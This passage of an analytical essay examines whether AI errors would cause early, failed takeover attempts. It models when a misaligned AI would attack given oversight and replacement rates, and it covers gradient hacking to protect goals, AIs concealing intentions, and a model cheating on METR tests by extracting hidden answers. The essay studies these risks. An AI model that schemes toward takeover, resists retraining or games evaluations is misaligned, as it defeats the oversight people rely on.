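The lowest of many estimates is usually too low, even if the estimates are right on average. The opposite happens in auctions, where the highest bidder wins and tends to have overestimated what the item was worth. Economists call this the winner's curse.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies this to any situation where one member of a group can act for everybody. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but only one had to think it a good idea. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

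In the formal model, N agents consider an initiative whose true value is V. Each wants to go ahead only if V is positive, but sees only V plus a random error. Let F(x) be the chance that an error is below x. If V is negative, an agent wrongly judges the initiative to be good with chance 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If V is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts mistakenly 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with a thousand it is practically certain, even if no agent is biased or selfish.

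titotal's AIs are deciding when to act, not whether to, but the statistics are the same. The difference is in who suffers. Bostrom and colleagues treat the curse as a harm to the common good, whereas premature attacks would harm the AIs' cause and could help people. A pact among the AIs to wait would not easily solve their problem. Bostrom and colleagues show that the curse also applies when any one member can spoil a plan that needs everybody, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. One impatient AI could do the same to a thousand patient ones. The others might form a cartel to stop it, but people might detect the cartel.

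An AI that knew about the curse could correct for it. A sensible bidder asks what the item is probably worth if everyone else has bid less, and lowers the bid accordingly. An AI that believes it is ready could likewise ask why none of the other 999 has moved. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the initiative is equally likely to have positive or negative value, and each agent's information is fairly noisy. If there are two agents, each should act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, rather than on any estimate above zero. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1.

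*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calculates how much this correction helps. Fifteen researchers each decide whether to write a paper that could be dangerous, and each has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, someone writes the paper about 99% of the time when it is harmful. Rational researchers cannot all stay silent either, because silence would then reveal nothing about what the others think, and each would have reason to trust a favourable impression. In equilibrium, a researcher with a favourable impression writes the paper only about 15% of the time, which lowers the chance of a harmful paper being written to about 43%. A majority vote would lower it to about 2%.

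Rational caution therefore reduces the curse by more than half but leaves much of it, and pooling opinions works much better. To pool theirs, hostile AIs would have to find one another, communicate secretly and trust one another, and they may not want the same thing. The researchers all want the right decision and don't mind who makes it. An AI whose rivals have different goals loses if one of them takes over first, so it has a reason to hurry that the researchers don't. titotal's argument also doesn't require every AI to be reckless. If 990 of the thousand correct for the curse and ten do not, those ten may determine when the first takeover attempt happens.

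### When the AIs share an error

The simulation makes the strong assumption that the AIs' errors are independent. If their estimates instead have a correlation of 0.9, each error has two parts, one that all the AIs share, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 years, and one specific to each AI, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 years. The estimates then cluster around a common centre, and the lowest of a thousand is on average only about two years below it. The expected first attempt moves from about 3.5 years to about 8.

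| Correlation between estimates | Average date of first attempt, in years | Chance that no AI moves too early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 37% |

With a correlation of 0.9, a thousand AIs give people about as much early warning as three or four independent ones would. The outcome also depends more on luck, because the shared error can shift every estimate at once. If it makes all the AIs two years too optimistic, the first will move at about year six, but if it makes them two years too cautious, the first will move at about year ten, when it is ready. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper that preceded their article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) make a similar point about luck in history, that many risky decisions may amount to a single bet if their outcomes are correlated.

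Nobody knows what the correlation would be, but it would probably be high among copies of one model, which share its false beliefs. Their estimates could still differ because of random variation in their reasoning or different experiences at work. Models from different companies might also share errors if they learn from much the same text. So a million copies of three models may be a million potential attackers with not many more than three independent opinions about when to attack. Extra copies still make some difference. With a correlation of 0.9, going from a thousand AIs to a million shortens the expected time to the first attempt from about 8 years to 7.

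### How long a careful planner would wait

titotal's AIs misjudge how long they need, but they do not weigh the risk of waiting against the risk of failing. A careful planner would do both. Let p(t) be its chance of success if it acts after t years, and let h be the yearly rate at which people or rivals find it out or replace it. The chance that it lasts t years is e⁻ʰᵗ, so its overall chance of success is

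p(t) · e⁻ʰᵗ.

This is greatest when p′/p = h, where p′ is the rate at which p grows. So the AI waits while its chance of success grows by a larger percentage per year than h, and acts when the two are equal.

For a concrete case, let p(t) = 1 − e⁻ᵃᵗ, where a larger a means that the AI gains strength faster. The condition then gives e⁻ᵃᵗ = h/(a + h), so the AI acts when its chance of success reaches a/(a + h). With a = 0.1, the results are:

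| Yearly rate of removal, h | Years it waits | Chance of success when it acts | Removed before it acts | Acts and fails | Acts and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 91% | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 60% | 33% | 7% |

These illustrative figures show that an AI can understand its own fallibility perfectly and still make an attempt that will probably fail. An AI whose developer replaces its models every two years on average faces an h of 0.5. Its best plan is to act in less than two years, with a 17% chance of success, because it is unlikely to get a better chance. Closer oversight and faster replacement would therefore lead to earlier attempts and more failed ones, but would greatly reduce the chance of a successful attempt.

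A sudden rise in h has the same effect. Suppose an AI facing an h of 0.01 has been preparing for five years and has a 39% chance of success. It would normally wait another nineteen years. But if another AI's failed attack leads to a crackdown that raises h to 0.5, the waiting AI is already past the point at which it should act, so it acts at once. titotal expects this kind of chain reaction, in which the remaining AIs rebel because they know that tighter security is coming.

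*Can the AI afford to wait* describes the same trade-off for an AI still in training. Further training might change the AI's goals, which could be as bad as deletion from its present point of view. Its developers might also apply new safety methods or drop the model because another company has released a better one. The AI would have to weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its chances improve. It would be under less pressure if it could protect its goals by manipulating its own training (gradient hacking), or if it expected its later goals to be similar enough to its present ones. The essay suggests that the first AI capable of a takeover might therefore be weaker than people usually imagine. It might still be below human level at many tasks and have many of the flaws of today's language models. One commenter doubts that AI systems will have fixed goals, in which case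 they would not rebel early to protect them.

The waiting model also assumes that the AI knows a and h. If a is really 0.1 but the AI believes it is 0.3, and h is 0.1, it will act after 4.6 years instead of 6.9. It will expect a 75% chance of success but have only a 37% chance. Experiments can test whether AI systems judge their own abilities well. In the discussion of *Can the AI afford to wait*, one commenter expects any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to think quite rationally overall. Another replies that training might make an AI rational about the world but not about its own values and future selves.

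The largest omission is the value to an AI of never attempting a takeover. An AI that gets nothing unless it wins has no reason to hold back, however poor its chances. titotal mentions an AI that would accept one chance in a million because the prize is a galaxy, though he doubts that such fanatics will exist. Most agents, however, have something to lose. If leaving people in charge is worth 10% as much to an AI as a successful takeover, it will not plan an attempt when h is 0.5, since its best plan offers only a 7% chance of success. It might prefer to trade and negotiate with people, as people with unusual goals nearly always do. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests that deals with early, less dangerous misaligned AIs could help people prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous ones later. A successful deal would also let people learn that an AI is misaligned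 without a failed attack.

### Whether self-doubt would stop it

Some people expect an intelligent system's awareness of its own fallibility to do more than change when it acts. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore considers scenarios in which people tell an AI to make everyone happy and it decides to put them all on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. The programmers protest, but the AI carries on. In Loosemore's view, it could do so only if it followed a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which it never questions its own conclusions.

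Loosemore finds this incoherent. A superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and the programmers' protests would be strong evidence that it had done so in this case. An AI that could ignore such evidence would presumably have done so throughout its development and never become superintelligent. He expects the AI to notice the contradiction and recommend a safer design for itself, one that decides what to do by checking against many different considerations.

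Critics reply that anyone who acts has to rely on conclusions that may be wrong. An AI can accept that it will sometimes make mistakes and still calculate that acting is better than doing nothing. Sometimes it would do better to think for longer or ask somebody, but it has to decide when to do so with the same fallible judgement. If it could tell in advance which of its conclusions were mistaken, it would not reach them. Critics also doubt that an AI that is good at finding plans must be equally good at judging their consequences. They argue that an AI would become more dangerous if it got better at finding plans but not at judging them.

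The waiting model supports the critics on one point. Suppose an AI halves every estimate of its chance of success. Halving p also halves p′, so p′/p does not change and the AI attacks on the same day. This self-doubt can prevent an attack only if it leads the AI to prefer never attacking.

Loosemore's argument works best for an AI that wants what its programmers want but has misunderstood them, because their protests show that it has made a mistake. A misaligned AI already knows that people would object to a takeover, so their objections give it no reason to doubt that the plan serves its own goals, though it might still doubt that the plan will work. His argument is therefore more reassuring about well-meant accidents than about deliberate takeover attempts.

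### Able to attempt and able to succeed

titotal's argument needs a gap between the ability to attack people and the ability to win. He expects a very large number of AI versions to fall between these two thresholds, including unfinished prototypes that are intelligent enough to escape from a laboratory.

One reason to expect a wide gap is that the early steps of a takeover resemble an AI's training more than the later ones do. Language models constantly practise writing persuasive text, which might help one persuade people to let it out of a laboratory, but they get no practice at defeating an army. They could therefore keep improving at the early steps without improving much at the later ones. Critics answer that clever people can teach themselves new fields, and that a general AI would do the same. But people of high general ability still find some subjects almost impossible to learn,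 and an AI might have similar trouble with long-term planning or social skills.

The gap also narrows as people give AI systems power, and systems between the thresholds may choose not to try. One critic points out that even psychopaths, who do not care about the harm they cause, tend to wait until they expect to get away with it.

People would get even less warning if AIs learned to hide their intentions reliably long before they were able to win. If early models were also content for later ones to take over on their behalf, they would have no reason to act early. Researchers could then catch and study only the models that were bad at hiding, which might differ in important ways from the others. Sceptics doubt that a model would care only about taking over the world and also identify closely enough with its successors to wait for them. They expect a tendency to act covertly to change gradually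 across generations of models, so people would first see it in smaller misdeeds.

How quickly AI systems cross the gap matters as much as its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that systems between the thresholds make one attempt every two years on average. The chance of at least one premature attempt is 92% if that period lasts five years, 39% if it lasts one year, and about 5% if it lasts five weeks. People would also have little time to respond to an attempt made during those five weeks.

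The period could be this short if AI systems rapidly improved themselves, with each version designing a better one. titotal accepts that his argument for early warnings would fail if an AI went from harmless to world-destroying too quickly, though he considers such a jump extremely unlikely. He adds that explosive improvement may begin only above some level of ability, and that weaker systems might make enough failed attacks before then for people to stop AI development altogether. This would require AIs to be capable of mounting an attack before they reach that level, but an AI might become very good at designing other AIs before it could do much else.

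Rapid improvement would make an AI that plans carefully more dangerous too. If a is 10 instead of 0.1, an AI facing an h of 0.5 waits less than four months and acts with a 95% chance of success.

### Relative power

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* that humanity has essentially already lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. This assumes that people cannot raise the level of ability an AI needs to succeed. Barak (2025), a computer scientist at Harvard, argues instead in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea, which has more than fifty nuclear bombs by the estimate he uses, might have ruled the world two hundred years ago with its present technology, but today it is poor and isolated.

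Barak concedes that a superintelligence with no equals would destroy humanity if it wanted to. But he expects there to be many, with some working for attackers, some for defenders, and many just earning money. More intelligence makes both attack and defence more effective. He thinks defenders can keep order much as police forces and armies do now, as long as they have a large enough advantage in intelligence over attackers. He also thinks the difficulty of an attack may grow faster than its size, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks, and causing extinction would be harder still.

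If Barak is right, the ability an AI needs to win keeps rising as the defenders improve, so a hostile AI may gain nothing by waiting. In the waiting model, once p stops growing, the AI's best choice is to act at once, with whatever chance it has, or not at all. Barak's argument fits well with titotal's observation that if hostile AIs are rare, there will be few warnings, but also many other AIs that could help people fight the hostile ones.

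The argument depends on defenders having most of the powerful systems. If one model runs most of the world's defences and turns out to be misaligned, the defenders' advantage could disappear all at once. The amount of defence needed to counter a given attack might also change. Barak allows for this, since intelligence may not help both sides equally, but he does not accept that technology will eventually reach a level at which civilisation is destroyed by default. He expects aligned superintelligences to discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. A reader of his essay objects that technology has increased the number of people one malicious person can kill, and that superintelligence could greatly speed up that increase.

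Barak says that an unaligned superintelligence could still cause massive harm. He thinks many large attacks, including Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and 7 October, would not have happened if the attackers had predicted the results better, since the attacks mostly did not advance their aims. Those attackers misjudged their chances much as titotal's early AIs do, yet they killed thousands of people.

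## How an AI's errors could themselves cause a catastrophe

Attackers who misjudge their chances can do great harm, and so can an AI that makes a mistake while only trying to do what its users asked. If such harmful errors are likely enough, fallibility raises existential risk overall.

### Why a more capable system might keep failing

Juggins starts by distinguishing knowing facts about a task from being able to do it. People mostly worked out the theory in textbooks by trying things and recording what happened, and someone who has read every book on surgery still has to learn to operate. Skill therefore comes from acting, failing and adjusting. There is always a harder task. A system that masters one level of engineering will go on to the next, because its users ask it to or because its own goals require it. What it learned on easier tasks will carry over only partly, since generalisation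 is never perfect. So at every level of ability, the system will attempt some things it can't yet do reliably, which Juggins calls the "incompetence gap".

As an AI system improves, it still makes errors, but on harder tasks. A weak system might botch a hotel booking, while a superintelligence might botch an experiment in very advanced physics. Juggins therefore expects a superintelligence's errors, as well as its abilities, to make it dangerous, and doubts that people would recognise those errors.

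This is also why juggins expects errors to give little lasting protection against deliberate killing. An improving system would soon find killing easy, but it would still cause accidents because it would have moved on to harder tasks.

One commenter replies that existing knowledge contains a lot of unused skill, so a capable enough system could do many new things without any new experiments. That would narrow the gap but not close it. The gap is also harmless where failure has no serious consequences, as with a mathematical proof that doesn't work. Juggins suggests that an AI that knew its limits, and so saw that its next action could be self-destructive, might become reluctant to do what people ask.

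A single error may be enough to cause a catastrophic accident, whereas a takeover needs many steps to succeed. Suppose each project on some very dangerous technology has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over fifty years, the total risk would be about 5% with ten projects a year and about 99% with a thousand a year.

### An accident with a powerful technology

Most accidents, even terrible ones, would not be existential. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out. A catastrophe that people survive is existential only if they permanently lose the ability to restore a viable civilisation or to influence its future.

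An AI accident that destroyed a city would not meet this standard. An accident is much more likely to meet it if the harm spreads by itself, reaches isolated places and outpaces every countermeasure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of mirror life. These organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. If scientists had not already warned of the danger, an AI doing biological research might have developed mirror life without understanding the risk.

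Shah and colleagues also mention ice-nine, a fictional substance from a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. An AI asked to design a new compound might produce something destructive without foreseeing the danger. Their approach to overseeing a misaligned AI is to give the overseer access to everything the AI knows, but they acknowledge that this would not help here because the AI doesn't know about the danger either.

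An AI's mistake could also start a nuclear war, for example if a military system misread a radar signal. The war might kill enormous numbers of people within hours, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could not rebuild.

In an accident, unlike in a takeover of the same size, the AI isn't trying to defeat people's response and might even help them. This advantage is smallest for something like mirror life, which could keep spreading without help from an AI.

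### A successor that its builder cannot control

An AI could also make a catastrophic mistake while building another AI. One commenter on juggins's essay expects the first AGI to be a good engineer but a bad strategist, and worries that it would build a greater superintelligence whose goals conflicted even with the AGI's own.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates a 60% chance that an AI will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he warns that small alignment errors would accumulate over successive generations. The accuracy of a technique that starts at 99.9% would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

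These figures are 0.999⁵⁰ and 0.999⁵⁰⁰, so they assume that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them, as the simplest model of a long plan does. If people or AI systems repaired nine errors in ten, the figure after 500 generations would be about 95%. However, an AI with the wrong goals may not try to correct them. If every generation uses the same technique, a flaw in that technique may also recur every time.

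Such a mistake would be existential if the successor could defeat people, or build something that could, before anyone noticed and shut it down. A system that was too weak to take over, or did not aim to, would then have built one that took over. The successor would be more capable than its builder, so its errors would protect people less. Fallibility can therefore lower the risk that one generation of AI takes over while raising the risk that the next one does.

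A careful AI might see this danger and wait. The same commenter points out that simulating a smarter mind amounts to building it, so an AI could not safely test its successor in simulation. If the universe will last a trillion years, an AI would lose almost nothing by taking an extra thousand years to get the design right. But an AI that expected its developer to replace it within two years could not be that patient, and neither could a company with competitors close behind.

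People may remain involved in improving AI for some time. AI has proven useful in AI research, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this does not show it can keep improving itself without human direction. As long as people choose and check the changes, they may catch a bad successor, though they are less likely to if they rely on AI to do the checking.

### Safety research that people wrongly trust

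People may ask AI systems to do the research meant to keep later systems safe. Shah and colleagues think this may be needed if AI greatly speeds up its own development, because people would otherwise have too little time to notice and react to new problems. The Decoder reports that AI agents have already beaten methods designed by Anthropic on a small-scale safety research problem.

People might eventually rely on an AI to judge whether another system is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this a "deference" argument. It considers current systems far from credible enough, but suggests that future AI advisers, if honest, could make better decisions than human regulators. An honest adviser could still be wrong, however, and people might not follow its reasoning well enough to notice. A second AI could check its work, but would miss the error if both systems had the same blind spot.

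Sienicki and Sienicki show how far an imperfect measure can mislead. Suppose a test rates AI designs for safety, and its rating is within ε of the true value for every design. If researchers choose the design with the highest rating, it will be at most 2ε less safe than the safest one available. On a 100-point scale, if the test is never off by more than 2 points, the chosen design will be at most 4 points less safe than the safest.

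The guarantee no longer holds if the error is small only for the designs they have tested. The test might be wrong by 2 points on ordinary designs but overrate a few strange ones by 40. An AI that searches hard for the highest rating will tend to find those strange designs. It could do so without intending to deceive, and it would truthfully report that the design had passed with an excellent score.

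Flawed safety research would often cause visible failures in weak systems first, and people could then correct it. The flaw would become an existential danger if it stayed hidden until people relied on the method to control an AI able to defeat them. Yudkowsky raises this danger when he warns that lessons from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. Widespread use of the method would increase the danger. Barak expects well-behaved AI systems to help defend people against hostile ones, but there might be few well-behaved systems if every company had relied on the same flawed research.

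Shah and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect general abilities to grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort. Developers could then test a method on successively stronger systems and discover mistaken assumptions along the way. Such testing would catch a flaw that grows gradually but might miss one that appears only when a system becomes able to recognise the test and hide the flaw.

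### Why Google DeepMind's researchers worry less about mistakes

Shah and colleagues define a mistake as an AI output that causes harm the developer didn't intend, when the AI didn't know it would cause that harm. They consider severe harm significantly less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse, in which a person directs an AI to do damage, or from misalignment.

They argue that where attackers are a threat, defences already have to withstand deliberate attempts to cause harm, and so should also stop accidental harm. Elsewhere, ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede that this is partly because harm has to be so great to count as severe. They also argue that mistakes result from a lack of ability or information, so more capable systems should make fewer of them.

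Developers can also keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, or use a "shield", a system that checks each action before the AI carries it out. Engineers used one to keep an AI that cooled a data centre within safe limits. Another precaution is to introduce a system in stages, as developers have with self-driving cars. Shah and colleagues think a mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm in the development of harmful technologies and in military use. In the military, competition could lead people to use AI despite the risks.

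The argument depends on developers taking these precautions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) agrees that the precautions should significantly reduce accidents, but notes that AI development often follows the habits of consumer software, where a failure is usually only an inconvenience. Aviation and nuclear engineering require extensive testing because their failures can be severe and irreversible.

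### Whether this reasoning extends to superhuman systems

Shah and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their paper covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the new risks of superintelligence for later work. They also expect supervision to become harder as an AI becomes more capable relative to its overseers.

Some of their precautions depend heavily on what the overseers understand. A shield works only if somebody can specify which actions are safe. Engineers know what temperatures a data centre can tolerate, but they would not know the safe limits of an unstudied organism. Introducing a system in stages works only if people can survive the early failures and learn from them. People can survive and learn from a self-driving car hitting a kerb, but perhaps not from a self-replicating organism escaping. Experiments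 in a sealed laboratory would provide an earlier stage, as long as the laboratory contained the organism.

Keeping AI away from dangerous work requires less of overseers. They don't need to understand an AI's biology research to forbid it from making new organisms. But they would still have to recognise in advance which research was dangerous, and stick to the ban while their competitors were tempted to break it.

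The claim that better systems make fewer mistakes is compatible with juggins's argument. A more capable system makes fewer errors at any given task, but people will probably use it to attempt more tasks, and harder ones. If a new system halves the chance of an accident in each project and companies run three times as many projects, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a fairly short series of outputs that directly causes harm, which also limits what their argument covers. If an AI builds a successor with the wrong goals, most of the harm comes later, from the successor, and would probably count as misalignment. Flawed safety research that people rely on for years doesn't fit the definition well either. So their reassurance applies mainly to accidents with technology.

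### When safety measures only delay the failure

If an AI is certain to fail eventually, preventing its early failures might do more harm than good. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) introduce this argument with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

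Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect the AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect the AI to have when it first fails.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, an apparently sound argument for a very implausible conclusion. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilisation does not obviously make them more dangerous over time.

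The argument has something in common with titotal's, since both imply that an early failure by a weak system is better than a later failure by a strong one.

Safety measures might prevent the failure altogether, but Cappelen and colleagues argue that all such measures depend on fallible people, institutions and devices. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage at random. Even a good chance of preventing the failure may not be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million. Safety measures that are certain to prevent the early failure but have a 50% chance of preventing the later one leave 500,000 expected deaths. If only the early failure happened, 10,000 people would die.

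But after an early failure, people might go on to build stronger systems and suffer the later failure as well. If the chance of this is r, the expected number of deaths without safety measures is 10,000 + 1,000,000r, so the safety measures are better if r is more than 49%. On these figures, whether the safety measures are better depends on how likely people are to stop, or to fix the problem, after the first disaster.

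Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it is clearly right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. They agree that this kind of case needs careful treatment, but reply that the destruction of the village might lead the town to improve its security. That reply is hard to reconcile with their response elsewhere to people who hope to learn from AI failures. There, they object that institutions may adapt too slowly to keep up with AI.

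In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objects that the main safety proposal is to pause AI development. A pause would stop developers from building more powerful systems, so the third premise is false for it. Cappelen and colleagues could accept this, since they mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. Their argument is aimed at measures that let developers keep building such systems.

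The argument is also weaker against measures that limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, and Cappelen and colleagues concede that such handles could be a great idea. Similarly, restricting an AI's access to laboratories might delay its first serious failure and make that failure less harmful.

### Whether accidents cancel the safety margin

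Suppose a flawless AI would carry a 10% risk of deliberate takeover, and errors would remove three-tenths of it. The takeover risk would fall to 7%. If errors also add A percentage points of existential risk through accidents, the total is 7 + A. Fallibility therefore lowers the total risk only if A is less than 3. (If the two risks are independent, so that their overlap has to be subtracted, the limit is about 3.2.)

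More generally, accidents must add less than the takeover risk multiplied by the share that errors remove:

| Takeover risk from a flawless AI | Share removed by errors | Accidents must add less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 30% | 3 points |
| 10% | 90% | 9 points |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3 points |

The last row implies that, for people who consider a takeover very unlikely, even a small risk of accidents is enough to make fallibility harmful on balance, because there is less takeover risk for errors to remove.

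Even if the ranking by Shah and colleagues is correct, fallibility could still raise the total risk. If accidents added 4 percentage points, they would be less likely than a takeover at 7%, but the total risk would be 11% instead of 10%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of A. It should include takeovers by successors whose goals an AI failed to control, since an AI that made no errors would have controlled them. Leaving these takeovers out would understate the risk from fallibility.

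If juggins is right, errors will remove a smaller share of takeover risk as AI improves, while the risk of accidents will remain. Fallibility might then lower the total risk at first and raise it later. People could reduce the risk of accidents without making AI any better at taking over, for example by keeping it away from research on self-replicating organisms.

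## What tests show about how capable models fail

If errors protect people less as AI improves, it matters how quickly AI systems are becoming reliable. Tests of existing models give some evidence on this. They also show how often a model repeats the same mistake and whether it can predict its own failures.

### Success on longer tasks

The best-known measurements come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updates as new models appear. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates each agent's success rate to the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon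 is defined the same way. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the agent itself usually works several times faster.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at most 0.19 |

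The figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Anthropic makes the Claude models. METR measured Mythos Preview on a newer set of tasks, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The 50% and 80% horizons can give very different impressions of a model. Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours, but it had an 80% chance only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour. Its 50% horizon was more than twice as long as GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

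METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, as The Decoder reported. Estimates for shorter horizons are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR (2026) switched to the newer tasks, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR (2026) later fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

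Cheating makes the results harder to interpret. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated. Counting them as failures lowers the model's success rate, but a model that can get around a test this way is hardly less dangerous because of the lower score.

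Newer results suggest that horizons are still growing quickly. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Relying on The Information's account of the update, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The task length that leading models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement instead of a checkable answer.

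AI agents do less well in OpenAI's own research work. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports from the company's figures that the agents complete, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

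Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data of this kind, that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier ones. A takeover would be very messy, so this evidence favours titotal's view that systems with impressive test scores will still blunder. But the agents at OpenAI are improving quickly. In March they completed only 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over.

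### Whether agents have a half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for why success falls with the length of a task. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. If h is the 50% horizon, the agent completes a task of length t with chance

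2^(−t/h).

This is the formula for a plan in which every step has to succeed, with minutes in place of steps. It predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon about 0.015 times as long.

The table above doesn't fit the first prediction well. The 80% horizons range from 0.09 to 0.22 times the 50% horizons, so the agents fail at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies.

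Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), has since given up the constant rate, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton added a second number, k, to the formula:

2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is much closer to the data than the prediction from a constant rate. Newer models have longer horizons but about the same k.

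The value of k makes a large difference to the chance of completing a very long task:

| Length of task | k = 1 (constant rate) | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| A hundred times the 50% horizon | practically zero | 0.002% | 2% |

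A takeover would probably take far longer than the longest task an early system could complete half the time. On a task ten times that length, the system's chance of success is about 60 times higher if k is 0.6 than if the failure rate is constant. Ord's correction therefore reduces the safety margin for long plans.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. If the rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would become 21% on tasks twice as long. The actual figure is 35%, closer to the 31% that a k of 0.6 gives. This is only a rough check, since employees choose which tasks to give the agents.

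A falling failure rate could reflect differences between tasks rather than agents getting better as they work. Some tasks may be hopeless for an agent and others easy. The hopeless ones would account for many of the failures even at short lengths, and the agent could still complete some of the easy ones when they are long.

The correction also makes very high reliability look further away. For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, whereas a k of 0.6 implies 50 seconds. But another curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as Hamilton's does. Ord concludes that nobody knows which curve is right. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

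### How long unreliability lasts

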